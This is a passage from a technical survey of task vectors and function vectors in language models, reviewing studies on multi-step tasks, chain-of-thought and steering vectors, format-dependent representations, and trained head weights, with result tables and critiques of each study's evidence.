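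The list of difficult tasks is also different for Qwen3. It includes the two counting tasks, but also English-to-French translation and choosing the first word of five. The last two don't need a running total, so keeping one can't be the only thing that makes a task hard to transfer. Counting is more likely to be a general difficulty because it is difficult for both model families.

### Where the missing information is

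Both studies find that the state at the arrow or last colon lacks instructions that later tokens have, but they differ on the first step. In the JSON experiment, the first useful state came after the arrow, at the opening bracket, while Li and colleagues found a working vector for the first operation at the last colon. These findings are compatible because in both cases the usable state forms just before the output that requires it. In JSON, the arrow comes before punctuation and the bracket comes before the first word, while in the mixed tasks the colon comes directly before the first answer.

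The two papers also differ over how much a later token holds. Tikhonov and colleagues treat the states at the punctuation as vectors for separate subtasks, and with these the correct token reached a probability of up to 0.93. Li and colleagues got between 20% and 46% from the commas and think that part of the instruction is elsewhere. The mixed tasks are harder than the JSON test, which measures the probability of one token that the model can usually copy from the description under a visible field name. In the mixed tasks, the model must produce a complete answer that isn't in the prompt, such as a capital city or an antonym, with only the vector to indicate which is wanted. The lower scores are therefore probably the better guide to how much of the instruction one comma carries.

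The states from the commas came from prompts about other words, yet they still induced the right operation on new words in a fair share of cases, so these results don't show that the model mixes the task with the input. The mixed tasks are evidence against a single, lasting representation of the whole task. Hendel and colleagues' equation has one $\theta$ for the entire answer, but here the model seems to form a new one for each part.

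Li and colleagues point out that they moved only one state at one layer at a time. A failure therefore means that this state was not enough, and methods that intervene at several layers might recover more. Their longer tasks also divide neatly at the commas, as the car records do at their punctuation. Ordinary writing, such as a summary or an argument, has few such clear boundaries between subtasks, so an experimenter would not know which token to take the next vector from.

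## Tasks that need intermediate results or long reasoning

In the mixed tasks, the model can work out each part of the answer independently. In other tasks, some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. To name the capital of the country where Machu Picchu stands, a model has to identify the country as Peru and then its capital as Lima. An example such as "Taj Mahal → New Delhi" gives only the landmark and the capital, and India appears nowhere in the prompt.

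The task is $g(f(x))$, where $f$ maps a landmark to its country and $g$ maps a country to its capital. The intermediate result $z = f(x)$ is India for one query and Peru for another, but the experimenter fixes the task vector before choosing the query. A fixed vector therefore cannot contain the right $z$ for every landmark, and at most it can trigger a procedure that computes $z$. The counting tasks have the same problem because the running total depends on the list.

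### What the vector can supply

Some hidden quantities do fit into a task vector. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on prompts such as "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2,", where the model has to infer the rule "add 4". The number to add changes between prompts but is the same for every query within a prompt, so the examples determine it. The task vectors for different numbers lay almost exactly on a straight line, and injecting a point between two of them usually made the model add a number in between. In contrast, the country of a landmark depends on the query, so examples about the Taj Mahal don't determine it for Machu Picchu.

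Even for a one-step task, the vector doesn't contain the answer. The country-to-capital vector doesn't contain "Lima", and the model retrieves the name from its weights. In a two-step task, the second retrieval can't start until the first has finished. A landmark-to-capital vector could specify both steps, finding the landmark's country and then its capital. For "Machu Picchu", the model must still find Peru, pass it to the layers that look up capitals, and retrieve Lima. It must do all this above the injection layer, unless the hidden state at "Picchu" already contains the country by then.

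### Knowing both steps but not the pair

Models often fail at tasks that need an intermediate result, even with examples in the prompt. Khandelwal and Pavlick (ICML 2026) used ten examples per prompt to test 18 two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a landmark is located, giving the birth year of a book's author, and adding 100 to a number and then doubling it. Depending on the task, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 failed on 20% to 100% of the queries for which it could do both steps separately.

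Larger models did better. On four of the tasks, the failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 to 39% in the largest, but it did not improve between 70 and 405 billion parameters. Models that write out their reasoning first did even better. OpenAI's o4-mini failed in 18% of such cases, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that answers directly. DeepSeek's reasoning model improved less, from 41% to 31%.

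Some of the failure may come from inferring the rule rather than carrying it out. When Khandelwal and Pavlick put an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2" before the examples, the failure rate fell faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to solving every pair whose individual steps it could perform. A task vector might help here because it can supply the rule, but it can't help a model that already has the rule and still loses the intermediate result.

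To see how the successful cases work, the researchers used the logit lens to look for the intermediate answer in the layers before the final one. When the model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym became visible first, but the director never became visible when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director. In 82% of individual cases, the signal for the intermediate answer was either very weak or strong. The signal was a poor predictor of accuracy, since models got answers right with and without a strong signal and sometimes failed even after finding the intermediate answer.

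The direct route was more common on tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding (its representation before the first layer) came close to the vector that the model uses to output the answer. Across tasks, the quality of this fit accounted for 65% of the variation in how visible the intermediate answer was. The argument about $z$ may not apply to these tasks, because the model may do in one step what the task defines as two, and a task vector would then have no intermediate result to leave out. Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't test this by injecting task vectors. The logit lens can also miss information that the model stores in another form, so "direct" means only that they did not detect an intermediate answer.

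Where they could detect an intermediate result, they tested whether the model used it. They took a single hidden state from a prompt for the German antonym of one word, at the point where the English antonym was most visible, and copied it into a prompt for the Spanish antonym of another word. The copied state carried over the first word's intermediate result, so the correct Spanish answer lost most of its support and the Spanish translation of the first word's antonym gained some.

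This is a problem for anyone who extracts a task vector with a dummy query. Traces of the dummy query do little harm on a one-step task, but on a two-step task the copied state may contain the dummy query's country, and the later layers may look up that country's capital. Averaging over many queries removes the particular country, but the model then has to compute the right country from the new query.

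### Moving a country between prompts

*Latent Concept Disentanglement* also shows where one model stores the intermediate result. Its prompts paired cities, universities or landmarks with a capital or a calling code, but never named the country linking them. Gemma-2-27B reached high accuracy with 20 examples. The researchers then copied the last-token output of two attention heads in layer 24 from one prompt into another.

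Suppose the first prompt asks for the calling code of a university in Switzerland and the second asks for the capital of a city's country. If the two heads hold "Switzerland", copying their output into the second prompt should make the model answer "Bern". If they hold the answer to the first prompt, the model should produce a calling code instead. In one such pairing, the capital of the copied country ranked first more than 40% of the time and in the top ten at least 73% of the time. Without copying, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

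A different set of heads, mostly in later layers, responded to whether the answer should be a capital or a calling code. Their outputs were similar even when the researchers shuffled the answers in the prompt, so that the examples showed only what kind of answer to give. So on these tasks the model keeps what the examples determine fairly separate from what depends on the query. A function vector could capture what the examples determine. But if it included the two heads in layer 24, averaging their outputs over many queries would produce a blend of countries that doesn't help with any of them.

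*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* also found that with only a few examples, the two heads already distinguished between countries to some extent, but copying their output had little effect on the answer. More examples sharpened the distinction and made the later layers use it. A vector might be able to produce this second effect, which amounts to an instruction to use the country. The copying experiments don't test that, because both prompts contained examples. The mechanism was also much weaker in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, where accuracy was lower.

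### Ordered relations and merging clusters

Some tasks can need a chain of reasoning steps of any length. For example, given "1 < 2", "2 < 3" and so on, a model could in principle work out that 3 is less than 9 by linking the pairs in between. In *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation*, Dutta, Ansari and Das (2025) extracted task vectors from Llama 3 for "less than", "divides", and "less than" on binary numbers. They kept ten examples in the prompt and made the task harder by using larger numbers in the query, up to 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 beyond those in the examples.

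In t-SNE plots, the vectors from the easier levels formed separate clusters, but these merged at the harder levels, starting at about 50 for "less than" and 70 for "divides". Dutta and colleagues interpret this as a limit on how much relational structure the model can represent.

The plots are weak evidence for that conclusion. "Less than" is the same task whether the numbers are small or large, so a task vector that separates task from input should stay in one place. The choice of queries also favours merging at high levels. Only a third of the new numbers allowed at level 30 were also allowed at level 10, but 78% of those allowed at level 90 were also allowed at level 70. Each level had only ten prompts, and nobody injected the vectors to test whether they had stopped working. In a separate test, with a written description of the relation in the prompt, Llama 3's average accuracy on "less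 than" and "divides" barely changed as the range grew.

Their theorem doesn't explain the merging either. It treats attention as linear and shows that the update a model makes from $k$ examples has rank at most $\min(k, d)$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. In Llama 3 8B, $d$ is about 4,000, and the prompts never had more than 150 examples, so the bound was always far below $d$.

### A vector added to written reasoning

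In a chain of thought, the model writes out its steps before the answer, so it doesn't have to hold intermediate results in its hidden states. Each result becomes text that later tokens can attend to. A task vector then only has to get the model to write useful steps.

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Vectors*, tried to capture the effect of such a chain in one vector. They start from an identity for a single attention head. When the model produces an answer token after a question and a chain, the head's output is

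$$\text{output with chain} = \text{output without} + \mu\,(\text{output from chain alone} - \text{output without}),$$

where $\mu$ is the share of attention that goes to the chain. The second term is the shift that the chain causes. It's different for every problem, since a chain about apples and a chain about train times contain different numbers. A single vector for the whole task can keep only what the shifts have in common.

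The vector has two versions, one extracted and one learned. The extracted vector is the hidden state at the answer tokens when a reasoning chain precedes them, minus the hidden state when it doesn't, averaged over up to 3,000 worked problems. The learned vector is a list of numbers trained so that a model given the question, the answer and the vector would have hidden states like those of a model that also saw the chain.

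At test time, they added the vector at one layer for every token the model generated. The baseline was the same model prompted to think step by step. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH contains competition problems, and MMLU-Pro covers many subjects. They also compared the vector with LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights.

| Model | Problems | Baseline | Extracted vector | Learned vector | LoRA |
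|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.5% | 79.0% |
| | MATH, easy | 69.9% | 72.0% | 71.9% | 70.4% |
| | MATH, hard | 47.9% | 49.7% | 50.9% | 48.2% |
| | MMLU-Pro | 33.2% | 35.3% | 35.1% | 33.8% |
| | Average | 56.4% | 58.8% | 60.4% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 77.4% | 78.6% | 78.2% | 78.6% |
| | MATH, easy | 62.0% | 63.2% | 63.8% | 63.5% |
| | MATH, hard | 34.6% | 35.7% | 36.4% | 36.3% |
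| | MMLU-Pro | 44.6% | 45.5% | 46.2% | 45.5% |
| | Average | 54.6% | 55.8% | 56.2% | 56.0% |

Apart from Qwen's results on GSM8K, no vector gains more than 3 points. The table reports scores from the best layer. Each test had 1,000 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Picking the highest score from about 30 layers could produce a gain of about a point by chance, which is roughly what the extracted vector gains in Llama. Averaged over all layers, the extracted vectors scored below the baseline.

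The middle layers gave the worst results, although they are usually the best place to inject a task vector for a simple mapping. Qwen scored 78.2% on GSM8K with the layer-6 vector injected at layer 6, but 66.3% with the layer-14 vector injected at layer 14, more than 8 points below the baseline. To find out whether the layer or the vector caused the drop, Wu and colleagues injected each vector at the other's layer. The layer-14 vector did even worse at layer 6, scoring 63.8%, while the layer-6 vector scored 75.3% at layer 14.

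They conclude that hidden states in the middle layers are too specific to each problem to have a useful average, and they found that these states vary in more directions than those in the layers above and below, as one would expect if the middle layers hold intermediate results. But 75.3% is close to the baseline of 74.6%, so the layer-6 vector may have had little effect at layer 14. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, and the vectors probably do too, so the layer-14 vector may have been too strong. The learned vectors were steadier and worked best in the first layers, though in middle and deep layers they could overfit and reduce accuracy.

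### Reasoning or a manner of answering

The same vector is used for every problem, so it can't contain the steps for solving any particular one. It could still contain something specific to a kind of problem, such as "set up an equation first", or it could merely make the model answer more carefully. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) explicitly aims for the second effect. To make a model more deliberate, it uses a direction extracted by contrasting prompts that ask for a direct answer with prompts that add "Let's think step by step".

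The gains in *CoT Vectors* could come from the vector helping the model compute something internally, or from it encouraging neater written reasoning. The baseline already reasons step by step, so the vector does more than switch that on, but it may only improve how the model writes out its steps. The vector is trained to make up for a missing chain of thought, yet every score in the table comes from a model that writes one. A stricter test would be to inject the learned vector and make the model answer immediately. If accuracy rose without any written steps, the vector would have to be helping the model compute something internally.

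### Choosing a vector at every token

Good reasoning shifts between different behaviours. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) compared reasoning texts by DeepSeek-R1 with answers by GPT-4o and listed separate behaviours to steer, such as restating the problem, deducing and testing an example. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) switched between vectors while the model was writing. Their results are the best evidence that vectors can help with long reasoning.

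They paired each base model with a "thinking" model made from it by further training on reasoning. They sorted the sentences in the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, using a small network that finds recurring patterns in the hidden states. Then they ran the thinking model's texts through the base model and noted every token where the two models predicted different continuations. For each category, they trained one vector to move the base model towards the thinking model's choice at those tokens.

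To solve a new problem, the base model writes the text while the thinking model reads along. If both predict the same next token, the base model writes it unaided. If they disagree, the thinking model's hidden state determines the category, and the base model gets the vector for that category before it continues. Here are the results for three thinking models that share one base model, Qwen2.5-32B:

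| Thinking model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, with vectors | GSM8K, thinking | MATH500, base | MATH500, with vectors | MATH500, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for good answers to practice problems. Across four pairs of base and Open-Reasoner-Zero models and three benchmarks, the vectors closed about 76% of the gap between base and thinking model, though only about 5% to 12% of tokens received one. They closed far less of the gap for the R1-Distill models, which learned by imitating another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, which matches their results if QwQ, trained in both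 ways, is included; the four purely distilled pairs average about 8%. They infer that reinforcement mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation teaches new ones. They also acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture what the distilled models do.

The results depended heavily on which vector was used and which tokens were steered. In two of the reinforcement pairs, picking the category at random cut the recovered share from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Steering at random tokens recovered 28% in the larger model and nothing in the smaller one.

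The thinking model makes all of those choices based on the problem and the reasoning so far. The vectors are fixed, but their sequence depends on the input, so the method avoids the argument about $z$ without refuting it. The base model writes the intermediate results into the text, and the thinking model uses them to make the next choice.

Venhoff and colleagues argue that a handful of vectors applied to a small share of tokens can't convey the answers themselves. This is plausible but not certain. Choosing one of 15 vectors conveys up to about 4 bits, so a hundred choices could convey almost 400, far more than a numerical answer needs, though nothing suggests that the vectors encode answers this way. A simpler possibility is more worrying. If the thinking model disagrees with the base model just before a wrong digit, the disagreement marks exactly where the base model is about to go wrong,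 and a push there may be enough to make it switch to its second choice. Replacing the thinking model's timing with a rule that never sees a correct continuation would separate help with reasoning from help with particular errors.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) also complicates the claim that base models already have the skills. It studies backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier step. The paper reports that a vector extracted from a base model reliably made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but did not make the base model do so. The base model had the direction but lacked the later computation that turns it into backtracking. The vectors of Venhoff and colleagues may succeed where this one failed because they were trained to change the base model's output, whereas an extracted vector is only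 a difference between hidden states.

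## Vectors that are weak or change with format and query

Counting and multi-step lookup are inherently hard to fit into one vector, but a task vector can also do badly on a task as simple as a weighted sum of six numbers. Yang, Lin and colleagues found this in small transformers they trained from scratch, so they knew exactly what the models had learned from (*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, 2025).

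### Weak vectors in small models

They used three kinds of task. The first is linear regression, where each prompt has its own hidden list of six weights $w$, and the examples pair an input $x$ of six random numbers with the output $w^\top x$. In the second, the output is $\sin(w^\top x)$. In the third, the input $x$ is a whole number below 1,000 and the output is the remainder when $ax+b$ is divided by 1,000. Here $a$ is 1, 2 or 3 and $b$ is 0, 1 or 2, so there are only nine possible rules.

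Yang and colleagues used prompts that start with a placeholder token, followed by alternating inputs and outputs. They copied the hidden state at an example's output into the placeholder's position in a prompt that contained only a query. In a three-layer model, this gave an average squared error of about 0.25 on linear regression, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. Prompts with real examples did slightly better. The model had therefore formed a usable task vector without being trained to do so.

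Small changes to the setup made the vector hard to find. When they trained models on prompts with an arrow between input and output, none of four extraction methods did clearly better than guessing. They suggest that an arrow already has a meaning for a model trained on ordinary text, but was just an extra token for these models. Models with five or six layers still learned the regression task from examples, but no single layer reliably held a good vector. A deeper model may be able to calculate the answer directly from all the examples without first storing $w$. If so, a model can be good at in-context learning without compressing the examples into the $\theta$ of Hendel and colleagues' equation.

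Yang and colleagues describe naturally formed vectors as weak and mixed with information about the query. They support the first claim better than the second. They copied each state from an example's output, before any query appeared, so it could be mixed only with the example inputs and not with the query. In their plots, the states for three rules formed clusters that overlapped considerably, which could be due to mixing with the example inputs or just to noise.

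### Rewarding the model for a good vector

To get stronger vectors, they added a second term to the training loss. For a prompt with $k$ examples, the model $M$ minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[\ell\big(M(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M([z, x_{\text{test}}];\, \tau_i),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the usual error $\ell$ on the next input after the first $i$ examples. In the second term, $\tau_i$ is the hidden state after example $i$ at a layer that the experimenters choose in advance. They inject it at the placeholder $z$ in a prompt with a fresh input $x_{\text{test}}$. Because they draw this input separately, the rule helps to predict its output, but details of the particular examples don't. Training therefore encourages the model to store the rule in $\tau_i$ and leave out the rest.

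In eight-layer models with ordinary training, the vectors were nearly useless on all three kinds of task. With the extra term, they worked nearly as well as real examples if the chosen layer was in the middle of the model or later. The first layer didn't work, presumably because one layer is too few to infer the rule. Accuracy with real examples was about the same with or without the extra term.

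The extra term also helped with some unfamiliar prompts. Compared with models given ordinary training, the models trained with it did much better when the rule for whole numbers changed partway through a prompt, and somewhat better when a square root replaced the sine. But they did worse on linear regression with weights three times the usual size.

The same architecture can store the rule in one hidden state when trained to do so, so the weak vectors in these models reflect the ordinary training objective. Storing six weights, or one of nine rules, is easier than storing the tasks in the earlier sections. None of these experiments tested a rule like swapping case.

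### One concept, two formats

Large pretrained models form strong function vectors for simple concepts, but the vectors depend on the prompt's format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) wrote prompts for seven concepts, including antonyms, translation and plurals, each in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in another language, and English multiple choice, where the model answers with a letter. They tested a small and a large model from each of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

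In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from prompts of the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 across the seven concepts. But two vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple choice. The multiple-choice antonym vector was much more similar to the multiple-choice plural vector than to the word-pair antonym vector.

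Within one format, the small remaining differences still grouped the vectors by concept. Hendel and colleagues' plots showed a separate cluster for each task, but they could not have revealed grouping by format because the format never changed. Opiełka and colleagues also tested multiple-choice prompts that required the word itself instead of a letter. The function vectors still grouped by format, so they were not doing so just because choosing a letter and producing a word are different tasks.

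They then looked for attention heads that represent a concept the same way in every format. They compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts and scored how well the similarity predicted whether the prompts shared a concept. A "concept vector" is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. In all four models, the top five heads by this score had none in common with the top five for function vectors, and the top 20 had at most four in common. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, but format still had some effect, since vectors from the same question type had an average similarity of 0.55.

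Their greater stability is partly built in, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for it. Injection is a more independent test. The prompts for this test contained three examples of one concept, then two examples of English-to-French translation, then a query. Models usually translate the query, and the aim was to make them follow the first concept instead. For the query "salty", the largest rises in probability after injecting an antonym vector into Llama 3.1 70B were:

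| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French word pairs | "su", up 31 points, and "dou", up 27 | "sweet", up 54 points |
| English multiple choice | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The tokens "su" and "dou" presumably begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet. The function vector carried over the language of the prompts it came from, and the multiple-choice vector carried over the bracket that precedes an answer letter. Across all concepts, function vectors had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors had a smaller but steadier effect when the formats differed. In another test, concept vectors from English prompts pushed the model towards Spanish antonyms when the rest of the prompt was in Spanish.

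Concept vectors are closer to being invariant than function vectors, but they had almost no effect in zero-shot prompts. They can strengthen a task that the prompt already shows but can't start one, so they are not transferable in the sense used here.

Function vectors from different formats can have some effects in common even when they are nearly orthogonal. Opiełka and colleagues copied the average output of single heads from intact multiple-choice prompts into English word-pair prompts whose examples no longer followed a rule. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23, and three of the top five were the usual function-vector heads. In the other direction, the best head raised it by only 0.02. No concept head was in the top five in either direction. The later layers can evidently respond in a similar way to very different vectors. Nadaf's results with templates support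 the same conclusion, since the similarity of two vectors was a poor guide to whether one could replace the other.

### Instructions instead of examples

Davidson and colleagues changed the source of the task information but kept the answer format. For about 50 tasks, they had a large Llama model write instructions, such as one to map country names to their capitals, and ran the function-vector procedure on prompts with an instruction instead of examples. To find the important heads, they spoiled the prompts by replacing the instruction with random tokens, encyclopedia text or an instruction for another task. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%.

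Instructions and examples rely on mostly different attention heads, which suggests that they don't lead to the same representation. The top 20 heads for each kind of prompt had 7 in common in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and 4 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The mechanisms still overlap more than chance would predict, since two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average.

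Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors by taking the heads that matter for one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs on the other kind. In most tests, heads chosen with instructions worked better on example prompts than heads chosen with examples did on instruction prompts. They conclude that following an instruction draws on heads that play a minor part in learning from examples, while the main heads for examples are less useful for instructions.

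The gain from adding both vectors is weaker evidence that they differ, since doubling one of them sometimes worked equally well. The paper acknowledges that a common representation could exist somewhere its method doesn't cover. The concept heads show how this could happen, since the function-vector procedure doesn't select them.

### New sentences, different ways to answer

A task vector also has to work on inputs that differ from the examples. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* tested this with sentences from reviews, using different combinations of words in the examples and the test. For "I do not call customer service often", the task could be to identify the word that marks the negation or the part of the sentence it affects.

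The model had to identify the words affected by a negation by copying them out, putting brackets round them or giving only the last one. With ten examples and no vector, Qwen3-4B scored 76%, 70% and 33% on these three formats, and GPT-J scored 57%, 23% and 25%. Knowing which words the negation affects should be enough for all three, so the models' ability depends heavily on the format even without a vector.

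Vectors transferred the first task well and the second poorly, as described in the section on rules that depend on the input. The test counted only sentences that the model had solved when given examples, so sentences it couldn't solve don't explain the low scores on the second task. The study suggests that either extracting several tokens is hard to recognise as a task, or the models are poor at identifying what a negation affects. The first explanation can't fully account for the low scores, because vectors had little effect in GPT-J even when the answer was a single word.

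Success on the first task may be weak evidence that the vectors represent negation. Every marker was "not", "no" or "n't", and a simple heuristic scored 65%, about the same as the two models did when given examples. A vector that only encoded "copy the negative word" would also do well on new sentences.

### What an average keeps

Researchers usually average over many prompts to get a task vector, which affects what the vector can contain. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, set out one way of doing it. They run the model on each query $x_i$ twice, once with an instruction or examples for task $t$ and once with the query alone. Subtracting the second hidden state from the first gives a difference vector for that query, and the task vector is the average over $N = 256$ queries:

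$$v_i = h(t, x_i) - h(\varnothing, x_i), \qquad v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i.$$

Here $\varnothing$ means that the prompt gives no task. To see what survives, add an interaction $r$ to the additive formula, so that $h(t,x) = m + a(t) + b(x) + r(t,x)$. The constant and the query part cancel in the subtraction:

$$v_i = \big[a(t) - a(\varnothing)\big] + \big[r(t,x_i) - r(\varnothing,x_i)\big].$$

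The first bracket is the same for every query. The second changes from query to query and, by the usual definition of an interaction, averages to zero over the queries. So the average is exactly the first bracket. Here are three made-up difference vectors for the antonym task:

| Query | Difference vector | Average of the three | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hot" | (5, 2) | (5, 0) | (0, 2) |
| "up" | (5, 1) | (5, 0) | (0, 1) |
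| "dark" | (5, −3) | (5, 0) | (0, −3) |

The residuals always sum to zero, so the average doesn't show how large they were, as with the made-up hidden states in the four-cell test.

Losing the second number can be an advantage. If it only reflects the choice of examples, it is noise, and averaging removes it. Yang and colleagues found that with a single prompt, the vector from their ordinary three-layer model did no better than guessing, but that it improved steadily as they used up to 50 prompts. Even the model with the extra training term needed five prompts before its vector matched real examples. (Their formula uses these prompts to choose the layer and doesn't show an average, but they describe the vectors from more prompts as more concentrated.)

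The loss is also harmless if later layers can recompute the second number from the query's token. But if they can't, and the number encodes, for example, whether to change a letter to upper or lower case, averaging removes information the model needs. A vector computed separately for each query could keep that information.

Averaging also keeps whatever the prompts have in common, even if it isn't part of the task. Every multiple-choice antonym prompt requires an opposite and an answer letter in brackets, so averaging over more of them makes both requirements clearer in the vector. Separating the two would take prompts in several formats.

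### Splitting a vector into parts

Horiba and colleagues then split task vectors into parts for classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few fixed labels. Other researchers had distinguished recognising a task, which includes identifying the possible labels, from learning which label goes with which input. Horiba and colleagues built a direction for each from the vectors $u$ that the model uses to score output tokens. With the labels "positive" and "negative", the recognition direction is $u_{\text{pos}} + u_{\text{neg}}$, which raises the scores of both labels relative to all other words. The learning direction is the difference between these two vectors, which raises the score of one label relative to the other.

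They projected the task vector onto these directions to get the parts $v_{\text{TR}}$ and $v_{\text{TL}}$, and kept the remainder as $v_\perp$. They then changed the proportions,

$$u(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha v_{\text{TR}} + \beta v_{\text{TL}} + v_\perp,$$

and searched for the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between 0 and 2 that gave the highest accuracy. Setting both to 1 gives back the original vector. These are the results on 500 new examples per task:

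| Model | Task | Instructions, original | Instructions, adjusted | Examples, original | Examples, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Film review sentiment | 11.2% | 79.6% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| | Subjective or objective | 48.8% | 67.8% | 48.8% | 67.8% |
| | Financial sentiment | 13.0% | 56.8% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| | News topic | 0.0% | 50.6% | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Film review sentiment | 0.4% | 84.2% | 69.8% | 85.0% |
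| | Subjective or objective | 55.2% | 61.6% | 58.4% | 64.4% |
| | Financial sentiment | 45.2% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 62.8% |
| | News topic | 14.8% | 65.8% | 57.6% | 67.6% |

Accuracy rose in all 16 comparisons, although two of them have identical figures throughout, which may be a copying error. The largest gains may come from producing labels more often rather than choosing between them better. Choosing between two labels at random would score about 50%, so a score of 0.4% means that the model hardly ever produced a label, and a stronger push towards both labels would fix that. Horiba and colleagues also tested both vectors at the layer where the adjusted vector did best, which may not have been the original vector's best layer.

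In a separate comparison at the original vector's best layer, the adjustment still helped, but so did the same search with random directions in place of the two meaningful ones. The meaningful directions had a clear advantage over random ones for vectors from instructions and a smaller advantage for vectors from examples.

Each part did roughly what its name implies. On two tasks with two labels each, adding the recognition part alone changed how much the model preferred labels over other words, but hardly affected which label it preferred. Adding the learning part changed both the gap between the right and wrong labels and the general preference for labels.

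In the two searches they plot in detail, accuracy was high where the recognition part was large and the learning part small. They suggest that the right label may already rank above the other labels in the query's hidden state, so it only has to rise above the rest of the vocabulary. Averaging may also contribute. The learning direction for a positive review is exactly opposite to the one for a negative review. If both kinds are equally common and equally strong, their contributions cancel in the average, and any learning part that remains is a fixed preference for one label. The information about which label is right for a given review is an interaction, and the model has to supply it from the review itself.

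Horiba and colleagues don't claim that interactions are small. In their example, a polite reply sounds positive but declines a request, and recognising the task changes which aspects of the text matter. A fixed sum of parts might then be too simple. They tried a task of this kind, detecting implied commitments and refusals in Japanese financial statements. Adjusting the parts improved the 1-billion-parameter model in its later layers but did little or nothing for the 8-billion-parameter model.

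## Whether richer vectors remove the failures

A task vector may fail because the model has no usable representation of the task, or because researchers searched for one too narrowly. The standard methods take the vector from one token, inject it at one layer and use it unchanged for every query. Function vectors also weight all selected heads equally and leave out the others.

Relaxing only the choice of token has had mixed results. Dong and colleagues gained at most about two points by injecting vectors at every arrow, while subtask vectors restored part of the later answers in mixed tasks. The methods in this section relax more than the choice of token, and most involve some training.

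### Trained weights for the attention heads

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, changed the function vector in two ways. Their Learnable Task Vector uses all the heads, each with its own trained weight, and has a separate vector for every layer:

$$v^{\,t}_{\ell} = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Here $\omega_{\ell j}$ is the trained weight, which can be negative, and $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the head's average output, as before. Each task has 448 weights in GPT-J, one per head, and the model itself doesn't change. Saglam and colleagues ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, added each vector at its own layer, and adjusted the weights to make the correct answer more likely.

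They compared the result with earlier methods on 15 text tasks, counting every query. One of these methods, in-context vectors, also uses a different vector for each layer but doesn't train any weights. These are the averages over the 15 tasks:

| GPT-J prompt | No vector | Hendel's task vector | Function vector | In-context vectors | Learnable Task Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3% | 26% | 24% | 31% | 41% |
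| Five shuffled examples | 42% | 53% | 53% | 55% | 66% |

The trained weights helped on tasks where GPT-J's function vectors had been weakest, but accuracy stayed low. Zero-shot accuracy rose from 3% to 19% on synonyms and from 3% to 16% on matching athletes to sports. On sentiment, the trained vectors reached 11% accuracy in zero-shot prompts and 95% when the prompt contained shuffled examples. Saglam and colleagues trained the vectors on prompts with shuffled examples, which already show the two labels, so training may never have required the vectors to supply those labels.

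Saglam and colleagues also tested numerical regression, using small GPT-2 models trained to infer functions from examples. They couldn't degrade these prompts by shuffling, so they made them too long. A model trained on prompts of up to about 40 examples makes larger errors when given 100, because it never learned to use the later positions. Function vectors reduced the error somewhat on linear functions, while in-context vectors increased it. The trained vectors, which have only 96 weights, kept the error close to its level at the training length.

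They conclude that the vectors encode the function, and point out that LoRA, which trained about 196,000 numbers, brought no notable improvement. But the long prompt still contains all the examples, so the vectors may only be repairing the effect of the unfamiliar positions. Injecting the vectors into a prompt with a query and no examples, as Yang and colleagues did with their regression models, would test the conclusion more directly.

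### More layers and more tokens

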